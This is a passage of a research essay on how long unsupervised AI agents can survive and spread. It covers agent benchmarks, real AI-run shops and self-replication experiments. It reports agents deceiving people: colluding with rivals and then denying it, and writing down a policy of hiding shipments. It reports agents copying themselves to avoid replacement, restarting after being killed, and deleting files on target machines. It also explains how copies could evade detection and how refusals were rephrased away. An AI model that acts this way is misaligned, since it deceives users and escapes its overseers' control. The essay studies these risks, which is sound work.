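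Estimates of how far open-weight models lag have also moved in different directions over time. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, longer than its July figure. Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months on general ability, slightly shorter than its May figure.

### What follows if the lag holds

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. OpenAI began rolling out Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match Astra between January and April 2027. Anyone could then run an agent of that ability, and no developer could cut it off.

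The same arithmetic gives a date for when models could complete a 192-hour task, the month of skilled work that the attack-agent researchers used as their target. Going from 40 hours to 192 takes log₂(192 / 40), or 2.3, doublings. At 3.6 months each, closed models would reach 192 hours around May 2027 and open-weight models between September and December of that year. If open-weight models trail by eight months on long tasks, as Kimi K2 Thinking did, they would reach it in early 2028.

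Open-weight models could fall further behind. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, including three unreleased models. Developers of open-weight models can't use those three, and comparisons with public models leave them out, so open-weight models are further behind the frontier than the table shows.

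Open-weight models may also do worse on the hardest tasks than their average scores imply. AISI and CAISI jointly tested how well Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, could exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading US models, and suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which may teach it to copy common solutions but not to find new ones.

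The lag could also shrink. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown in frontier development, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. If closed developers slowed down and makers of open-weight models did not, the gap would close. Kimi K3 also helped with exploit development without refusing, so safety training would do little to limit an agent built on it.

### Why recovering from errors matters

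An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, as in Anadkat's example. Over 50 steps the chance falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, an unrepaired error occurs on only 0.5% of steps, and the chance of success becomes 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%. With n steps, an error rate e and a share r of errors that the agent repairs, the formula is:

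P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

| Agent | 50 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate, repairs nothing | 7.7% | Below 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 99% accurate, repairs nothing | 61% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 95% accurate, repairs 90% of errors | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| 95% accurate, repairs 99% of errors | 98% | 90% | 78% |

The agent that repairs 90% of its errors does better than one that makes a fifth as many errors but repairs none. To match it without repairs, an agent would need to be 99.5% accurate. In the formula, halving the error rate has the same effect as halving the share of errors that go unrepaired. In practice, recovery offers more room for improvement because many errors are easy to repair. A failed command usually returns an error message, and the agent can read it and try something else.

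The calculation assumes that errors and repairs on different steps are independent, which they often aren't. An agent that writes a false belief into its notes will read it again at every later step. It may also check its work with the same model that made the mistake, and so miss the problem twice. If errors cluster, some runs go very badly and others have no errors, so the success rate can be higher than the formula predicts.

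Some mistakes can't be repaired. Summer Yue's agent deleted mail, and an agent with a wallet can send money to the wrong address. If 5 of the 50 steps are irreversible, the agent that repairs 90% of its other errors succeeds 62% of the time instead of 78%. METR's tasks rarely include such steps. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's caveat that very few of its tasks punish errors and few require careful use of a limited resource. An agent that has to pay for its own computing has limited money and can lose it through errors.

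An agent can also keep running after it fails a task. Unless the harness has a stopping rule that detects the failure, the loop continues from the mistake and the running time keeps growing.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

If errors were independent and every extra hour of work carried the same risk of an unrepaired error, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The measured ratios are lower. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon, and GPT-5.2's was 14%. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 7%.

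The wide gap means that models fail on some tasks that take a person an hour but complete others that take days. This fits the finding that GPT-5 always succeeds on some tasks of a given length and always fails on others. Someone who needs reliable results from an unsupervised agent should plan around the 80% figure, which for Opus 4.6 was about an hour. An attacker who can easily retry may care more about the 50% figure. Even 80% is a low standard for an agent that handles money. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

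### What METR's tests can't measure

Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes. Most of the tasks behind METR's original chart took people eight hours or less. By February 2026, METR (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's limit was, and the interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR now labels estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

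Estimates also shift when the tasks change. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, and the following month Lee gave GPT-5's horizon as three hours. Such changes could easily account for a difference of an hour between an open-weight and a closed model.

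Some doublings of task length are harder for models than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Open-weight models that progressed quickly through the first range might therefore progress more slowly through the second.

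METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

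Records of real work give much lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. On these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research work is only a few hours, compared with the working week reported for Astra on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal data grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

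Naam concludes that the charts mislead people about what AI can do. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and compares its horizons to what a new hire with no background knowledge could do. OpenAI's researchers work with code and plans that a newcomer would not know, so one would expect a lower figure.

Unsupervised agents do varied work, and success rates can differ widely by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. An agent that wakes on a timer, checks something and reacts does work closer to monitoring. Even if open-weight models perform considerably worse than OpenAI's agents, they could be dependable enough for that kind of work well before they can carry out a month-long project.

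## What goes wrong in runs of weeks or months

A time horizon describes one task, but an agent that runs for months does thousands of small ones. Even if each is easy, a mistake in one can spoil everything after it. Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests agents in simulated businesses and in real shops.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 to run a simulated vending machine and charged them a fee of $2 a day. The agent found wholesalers, ordered by email, set prices and instructed a helper agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated daily sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. The agent saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, so it had storage for notes. A run ended after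 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time.

Nine closed models had five runs each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, while a person with no preparation made $844 in a single attempt. But Sonnet sold nothing in at least one run, and every model, on average, stopped making sales before its run ended.

Most of the breakdowns began with the same small error. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models settled on another explanation and acted on it:

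- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its shortest run, also misread the rules and took ten days without sales to mean failure. It declared the business closed, saw that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. After that it refused to continue.
- o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and did so for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.
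- Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had cheated it. It emailed legal threats every day, and its deadline shrank from 30 days to one second.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash announced at message 245 that the business had failed. Some 800 messages later it noticed the date on an old delivery email, told its helper to restock and made some sales.

Whenever a model didn't use a tool, the harness sent it a reminder to continue its mission. These reminders gave Gemini a chance to recover but also kept Sonnet's failed run going for almost 700 more messages. Simulated time advances only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that stops using tools pays no more fees and can't go bankrupt, whereas the bill for a rented server would keep growing.

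### Open-weight and closed models over a simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lengthens the test to a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. The table combines the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), both from late September 2026.

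| Model | Weights | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $9,235 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $8,314 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | $8,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | $7,524 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | $5,422 |

GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, made a little over half as much as Astra and about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The difference from Opus 4.6 is well within the spread between runs. Andon Labs puts the best Chinese models about 111 days behind the best Western ones, close to the lags measured on other tests. It also projects that they will catch up in October 2027, but this extends two straight trend lines more than a year past the data.

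These results largely supersede the 2025 findings. According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate through the whole year. They could still do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

Open-weight models may also do worse against rivals. TechFeed reports that in one July round of a version where several agents sell at the same location, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and the open-weight Kimi K3 with $3,200. Those agents could email, trade with and pay one another. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 steered competitors towards expensive suppliers in an earlier contest and later denied it.

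The simulated profits do not show that a real agent could pay its way. Model access for the year cost $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, a small fraction of what the agents earned. But the simulation supplies customers every day, while the real agent Sami could not find any. In the simulated year, no password expires and no website changes its login page.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the original paper and treated a supplier's closure as a trap. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came 12th. That score is weak evidence of how the model would run a business it believed was real. A final balance also doesn't show why a model failed, and *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, criticises tests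 that report only the outcome for this reason.

### Claudius and the customers who cheated it

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic moved the experiment into Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, that sold snacks from a small refrigerator to Anthropic employees, who messaged it on Slack.

Claudius lost money. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't checked what they cost. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it said it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

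Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to the required research.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised Claudius as its chief executive. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents sent each other congratulations for hours, ending in messages about "eternal transcendence". Such a loop can occur without a software fault, because each message prompts a reply and the model continues the tone of what is already in its context. The praise escalates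 until something outside the conversation interrupts it. Stricter prompts eventually stopped the loop, but people had to notice the problem and write them.

One employee also got around the hierarchy by persuading Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new chief executive. Claudius ended up announcing that a human colleague had won the job, and the project's overseers had to take back control. If an abandoned agent accepted a false boss in this way, nobody would be there to undo the mistake.

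A tougher test followed in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where reporters set out to break the system. The agent's shop started with $1,000. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists talked the agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The run ended because the money ran out, while the agent was still working and had followed each step of the reporters' arguments.

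Later simulations include this kind of pressure, and the models do better but still make mistakes. Futurism quotes Andon Labs on a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

### A shop that stays open at a loss

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco, on 10 April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna hired painters and two shop assistants and chose the stock.

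Luna, the AI running a San Francisco boutique, forgot to schedule anyone for the opening weekend but found someone at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article drawing on The New York Times, mentions trouble with memory and consistency. It also cites an employee who said that Luna ordered candles constantly.

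The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Rent takes half of that daily amount. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed to a reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was still losing money.

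None of this closed the shop for good. Andon Labs employs the assistants and guarantees their pay, handles legal matters and steps in when needed, so the shop's survival depends on the company's willingness to keep supporting it. A second venture, a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described its first two weeks. That is too short a period to show much, because a new café with an unusual manager attracts curious visitors.

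### The AI Village

The AI Village gives agents much more varied work than running a shop. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own Linux computer, full internet access and a Google account, and shares a group chat with the others. Over nine months, 19 models worked on 16 goals that lasted 20 to 80 hours each. The AI Village blog lists raising money for charity and building an audience on Substack among the goals.

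Models sometimes followed the wording of a goal but not its purpose. When told to empty an inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. While playing chess, it wrote an explanation in which a human was operating its computer, had become slow and needed coffee.

The Village has run for longer than most experiments, but its agents ran for only two hours each weekday at first and later for four, which is 20 hours a week. Staff also set a new goal every one to four weeks, which gives a stuck group a fresh start that an unsupervised agent doesn't get.

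### How notes carry an error forward

Backlund and Petersson found that a full context, with old text starting to drop out, did not appear to explain their agents' breakdowns. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context was full by day 51, yet it kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, long before its context would have filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more history did worse.

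So a full context doesn't cause the first mistake. It can make a mistake permanent, because it separates a conclusion from the evidence for it. With Haiku's undelivered order as the example, the process would work like this:

1. The agent checks its stock too early, finds nothing and concludes that the supplier has kept the money.
2. It writes the conclusion in its notes, "this supplier does not deliver", without recording when it checked.
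3. The run continues, and the harness drops or summarises the older text. The delivery email disappears from view.
4. At the next wake-up the model reads the note alongside its instructions. Nothing in its context contradicts the note, and nothing marks it as a guess.
5. The agent acts on the note by avoiding the supplier, and writes new notes that assume it is true. Someone who corrects the first note now has to find the others.

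Claudius shows that such notes can record events that never happened. On 31 March 2025 it referred to a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and when employees told it that it had no body, it tried to alert Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with those staff that never took place, in which they supposedly told it that someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this as the explanation and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or exactly how it ended.

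A note can also turn one bad decision into a rule. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers, so it no longer had to decide each time whether to be dishonest.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the agent finds its errors. Suppose that each day it writes a serious false note with probability p if it doesn't already have one, and finds and removes an existing one with probability q. Over a long run, the share of days on which it works from a false note is:

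share = p / (p + q)

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of writing a false note and a 10% chance each day of finding and correcting it. Over a long run, it will work from a false note on about 9% of days. If the daily chance of correction falls to 1%, that rises to half. If the agent never finds its false notes, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of having one after 100 days, and it will keep that note from then on. If a person reads the notes once a week, correction becomes considerably more likely, but a neglected agent loses this check.

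Summer Yue's agent failed in the opposite way, losing a true instruction when a summary left out her order to wait for approval. Neither failure depends on whether the model's weights are open.

### Restarting an agent that has failed

Many failures in long runs are common software faults, such as a dropped connection, that ordinary software can repair. Most Linux systems include a supervisor program that can check whether the agent's process is running and restart it if it has stopped. If an agent crashes every ten hours on average, its chance of running for a week without a crash is about one in 20 million. If a supervisor restarts it within a minute each time, it runs 99.8% of the time.

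The harness can use the same method on the model's context. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, describes a loop that starts each round with a fresh context. The program reads a plan, a progress file and a list of rules from disk, does one piece of work, updates the files and exits. This clears away a confused conversation, such as o3-mini's 1,300 messages without a tool call. Osmani thinks anyone can build such a loop in an evening with a short script and one data file.

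When a supervisor restarts an agent each time it fails, crashes no longer end the run, and the remaining faults are those a restart can't fix.

| What went wrong | What a restart does |
|---|---|
| The program crashed or lost its connection | Usually fixes it |
| The model stopped using its tools or got stuck in a conversation | Often fixes it, if the old conversation isn't loaded again |
| The notes contain a false statement | Nothing, because the agent reads the same notes again |
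| A password expired or a platform closed the account | Nothing, unless the agent can open a new account |
| The money ran out | Nothing until someone adds more |
| Someone tricked the agent | Nothing, and the same trick may work again |

Restarts can also hide a fault. If the fault is in a file the agent reads at startup, the agent crashes again after each restart. By default, the standard Linux supervisor stops restarting a program after five starts within ten seconds, but a program that runs for a minute before each crash never reaches that limit. Each attempt may also include a few paid model calls.

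The investor Tunguz (2026) has run his own agent with automatic repair for several months. The recorded error rate rose from zero to 34%, which he attributes to the repair system exposing errors before it reduces them. If he is right, the earlier zero meant only that errors were not being recorded. He still concludes that a person has to make some of the decisions.

### Surviving without achieving anything

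A supervisor and a timer can keep an agent running for as long as its bills are paid, but neither checks whether it is doing anything useful. For example, OpenClaw's heartbeat can wake an agent every half hour for months even if the agent never completes a task.

Backlund and Petersson found a version of this when they removed the $2 daily fee from GPT-4o mini's vending machine. Sales did not increase, and the agent tended to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. An owner who pays all of an agent's bills creates a similar situation, though newer models may behave differently, since GPT-4o mini is small and from an earlier generation.

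An agent's competence and its survival therefore need to be measured separately. GPT-6 Astra has the best score in the simulated year, but OpenAI can stop any agent that runs on it. An agent on GLM-5.2 would probably earn less but could run for longer. An agent using a small model on a computer in someone's spare room could keep running even if it hadn't completed a task in months.

Even a forgotten agent can do harm, because it still holds passwords, perhaps a wallet, and instructions to answer messages. A stranger who poses as its owner can get whatever access the owner gave it, and the owner is no longer watching for signs of misuse. Posing as the owner worked on one of Shapira and colleagues' agents.

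### The test nobody has run

No published experiment has left an open-weight agent alone for months with real money and people trying to cheat it. Vending-Bench 2 includes open-weight models and dishonest suppliers, but it simulates the money and the year. Claudius had real customers who tried hard to cheat it, but it ran on closed Claude models, and in the office shop it had to check with a person before buying anything. Shapira and colleagues let people attack open-weight agents, but only for two weeks and with the agents' owners on hand. The OpenLife agents had a real allowance for about twelve weeks, but the researchers repaired their failures.

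To run the missing test, researchers would have to publish a budget in advance, leave every fault unrepaired, and record when and why each agent stopped. They would also have to record when each agent last did something useful, which may be much earlier. They would need a way to stop the agents if the agents began to harm outsiders, and this would be the only difference between the test and the case it was meant to study.

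## Experiments in which models copied themselves

An agent survives the loss of its machine only if a working copy is already running somewhere else. That copy needs the model's weights, the software that runs them, the harness and a starting instruction, and all of it has to work without a person's help. Several research groups have tested whether models can make such a copy. Their experiments differ mainly in how much of the job the researchers did for the model beforehand.

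### Fudan University gave the models access

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published their first paper on self-copying in December 2024. A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), then tested 32 models from developers including Microsoft, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The researchers chose open-weight models so that no copy would depend on a developer's server.

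Each model ran in a simple harness with command-line access and was told to replicate itself on a second machine. The prompt included the credentials for that machine, so the model did not have to break in. Both machines were containers, which are isolated parts of one physical server that behave like separate computers. The model had to transfer its weights and harness, install missing software, and start the model and harness on the second machine. The researchers deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of software to install. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy was running and answered a greeting.

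Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves at least once in ten attempts. The best, Mistral Large and a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, each succeeded seven times. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30% of attempts according to the paper's results section, but the introduction gives 10% for that size. Ten attempts are too few to pin down a rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. There is stronger evidence for the general pattern that success rose with a model's score on a broad benchmark, and no model with an average score below 39 copied itself.

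Pan and colleagues also tried three harder situations with Qwen2.5-72B:

- The target machine lacked software, free network ports or disk space. The agent installed what was missing, ended other programs and in some cases deleted files on the target to make room.
- A notice announced that a new version would replace the agent. The agent had instructions to keep the system operating and preserve its running processes, and it copied itself to another machine.
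- The prompt asked the agent to prevent its process from being killed. It set up a supervisor program, and when the researchers ended the agent, the supervisor restarted it.

The researchers describe the second case as copying without explicit instructions, though an order to keep the system operating is close to an explicit instruction to copy. The third case was a single run, and a supervisor does not help an agent if its host cuts the power.

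OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of the self-copying task and judged the risk minimal. Pan and colleagues replied that the companies' harnesses had probably failed to bring out what the models could do, and that some of the models that copied themselves ranked well below the companies' models on public benchmarks. The Fudan task was easier than the companies' in one respect, because the prompt gave the models their access credentials.

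### RepliBench tests the skills separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test suite, RepliBench, that divides self-replication into four groups of skills: obtaining computing and other resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed a 50% threshold on 15 of the 20 task families.

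That threshold is lower than it sounds because it uses pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts at a task has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰). An unattended agent benefits from repeated attempts only if its failures leave it free to try again.

Testing the skills separately also makes an agent look more capable than it would be in a complete run. If a model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the four groups of skills, and the chances were independent, it would succeed at all four about 6% of the time. Separate tests do show which skill holds a model back.

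The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models' success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI describes the tasks as simplified, and it found no evidence that models try to copy themselves spontaneously.

### Palisade Research made the models break in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested agents without the help that the Fudan models had received. They gave each agent a single instruction, to get into a second machine and install a complete working copy of itself there. Each target ran a web application that the researchers had built with one deliberate security flaw. They gave the agent the target's address but did not tell it what the flaw was. Nobody intervened during a run.

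The researchers counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests. Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, so the researchers had them install the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model that did the work | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
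| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Counting refusals as failures changes some of these results considerably. Qwen3.5-122B declined 77 of its 124 runs, often calling the task unauthorised access, so its success rate falls from 19% to 7% if those runs are included. For an operator preparing a release, the higher figure is closer to the truth. Air and colleagues found that the refusals were inconsistent and that describing the task differently could get around them, and anyone running the weights can also remove refusals through further training. But a copy that nobody supervises has only the prompt it inherited, so if it refuses, the attempt fails.

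Most models were better at breaking into the target than at copying themselves onto it. GPT-5 gained full control of the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 30 of 47, and most of its failures after that point came when it handed the copying to a second agent. Air and colleagues attribute many of the models' failures after gaining control to overflowing context windows and transfers that timed out, which a better harness might fix.

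The paper also stresses how fast the results improved. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. The claim that Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4 needs qualification. Both scored 33%, but Qwen3.6-27B moved a much smaller model, used a different harness, and had help from a second agent.

The 81% success rate also doesn't apply to later copies. When Opus 4.6 succeeds, it creates an agent that runs on Qwen, and that agent would have to make the next copy with Qwen's abilities. Anthropic could cut off Opus 4.6 but not the Qwen agent.

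### One chain of three copies

Air and colleagues tested whether copies of Qwen3.5-122B could make further copies, in three successive steps. After a successful first step, they saved the machine exactly as the agent had left it and used the saved machine to attack a new target. They did the same for the third step. Excluding refusals, the success rates for the three steps were 19% (9 of 47), 9% (10 of 114) and 6% (6 of 94).

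Multiplying them gives the chance that one agent, with one attempt at each step, would complete all three:

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%

This calculation assumes that attempts at different steps are independent, that no copy refuses, and that a typical copy is as good as the saved ones, which the researchers had already seen working. Counting refusals lowers the result to about one in 11,000. But the calculation also assumes that a copy gives up after one failure. If each copy made 17 attempts, the chance of completing all three steps would be about 52%.

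The researchers then ran the whole sequence without saved copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, three of which each had a different flaw, and started Qwen3.6-27B once on the first. It copied itself to the second machine, from there to the third, and from there to the fourth. Making all three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still able to continue.

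This is the clearest demonstration so far that the process can run unaided. But it is a single chain, and the researchers don't report whether other attempts failed. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33% per step, a three-step chain would succeed about one time in 27 if no copy retried. The researchers also configured each machine in advance so that the next target always appeared at the same address.

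### The reproduction number

Whether copies spread depends on their reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the average number of people one patient infects. For a self-copying agent, it is the average number of working successors a copy makes before someone shuts it down. The number of copies tends to grow if this average is above one, and the lineage dies out if it is below one, even if the first copies were easy to make.

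With n attempts before shutdown and a chance p of success at each, the reproduction number is:

R = n × p

If 6% of attempts succeed, a copy must make about 17 attempts to produce more than one successor on average. At 19% it must make six, and at 81% two. This is Qu and colleagues' condition that new copies must appear faster than hosts remove old ones, expressed per copy instead of per day.

The number of attempts a copy can make depends on how quickly defenders remove it. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take as long, 17 attempts take roughly 9 to 17 hours. At an hour per attempt, an owner who finds and removes a copy within 12 hours of its first attempt would hold R to about 0.7. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time organisations need to detect an intrusion, which would allow 240 attempts and an R of about 14.

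That second figure is almost certainly too high. It would be right only if suitable machines never ran out and owners went ten days without noticing that someone else's model was occupying an expensive processor. Failed attempts also leave traces, so a copy that has to try often is easier to find. The formula is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting an outbreak. For example, halving the time to detection has the same effect as halving the agent's success rate.

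### Weak targets and no defenders

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in the study, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in an interview with The Guardian. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he thought the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also pointed out that ordinary malware has copied itself for decades.

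Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their targets had one simple flaw each and none of the protections that companies normally install, and real web applications rarely store the login details an agent would need next. They reply that the study's main contribution is to show what happens after a break-in, and that other research already shows open-weight models getting better at the break-in itself. That is reasonable, but it means that 19% and 33% are not estimates of success against a defended network. Any rate from these experiments would have to be reduced substantially before it could be used in the formula for R.

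O'Reilly's second objection was that an intruder who sends 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, so his figure is reasonable. Air and colleagues answer that detection is harder than it sounds. The agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to look for. Large transfers are also routine wherever people work with AI models.

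Open weights weaken the objection further. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, instead of sending it from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. To the target's owner, such a download looks like an employee fetching a popular model. It also means that an agent built on a published model needs to copy only its harness and instructions, which are a few small files.

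### Copying without an instruction to copy

The agents in both the Fudan and the Palisade main tests copied themselves because their prompts told them to. Air and colleagues reply that they set out to measure whether a model can copy itself if it tries (capability), and that whether it would try on its own (propensity) is a separate question. This distinction matters a great deal for agents that nobody intended to spread, but less for an unleashed agent, whose operator would write the instruction.

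In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves when their prompts never mentioned copying. They ran each agent as a service in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and stops copies of a program on request. Each agent could change how many copies of itself were running. The researchers tested 21 configurations of 18 models, ten times each, in two scenarios.

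In the first scenario, the service slowed down under heavy demand and the agent had to restore normal speed. Adding copies was a legitimate solution, and three were enough. In the second scenario, an outside process kept removing copies to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. The researchers recorded "overuse" when an agent made more copies than the task needed.

| Model | Weights | Overuse under heavy demand | Overuse under removal |
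|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | Open | 100% | 0% |
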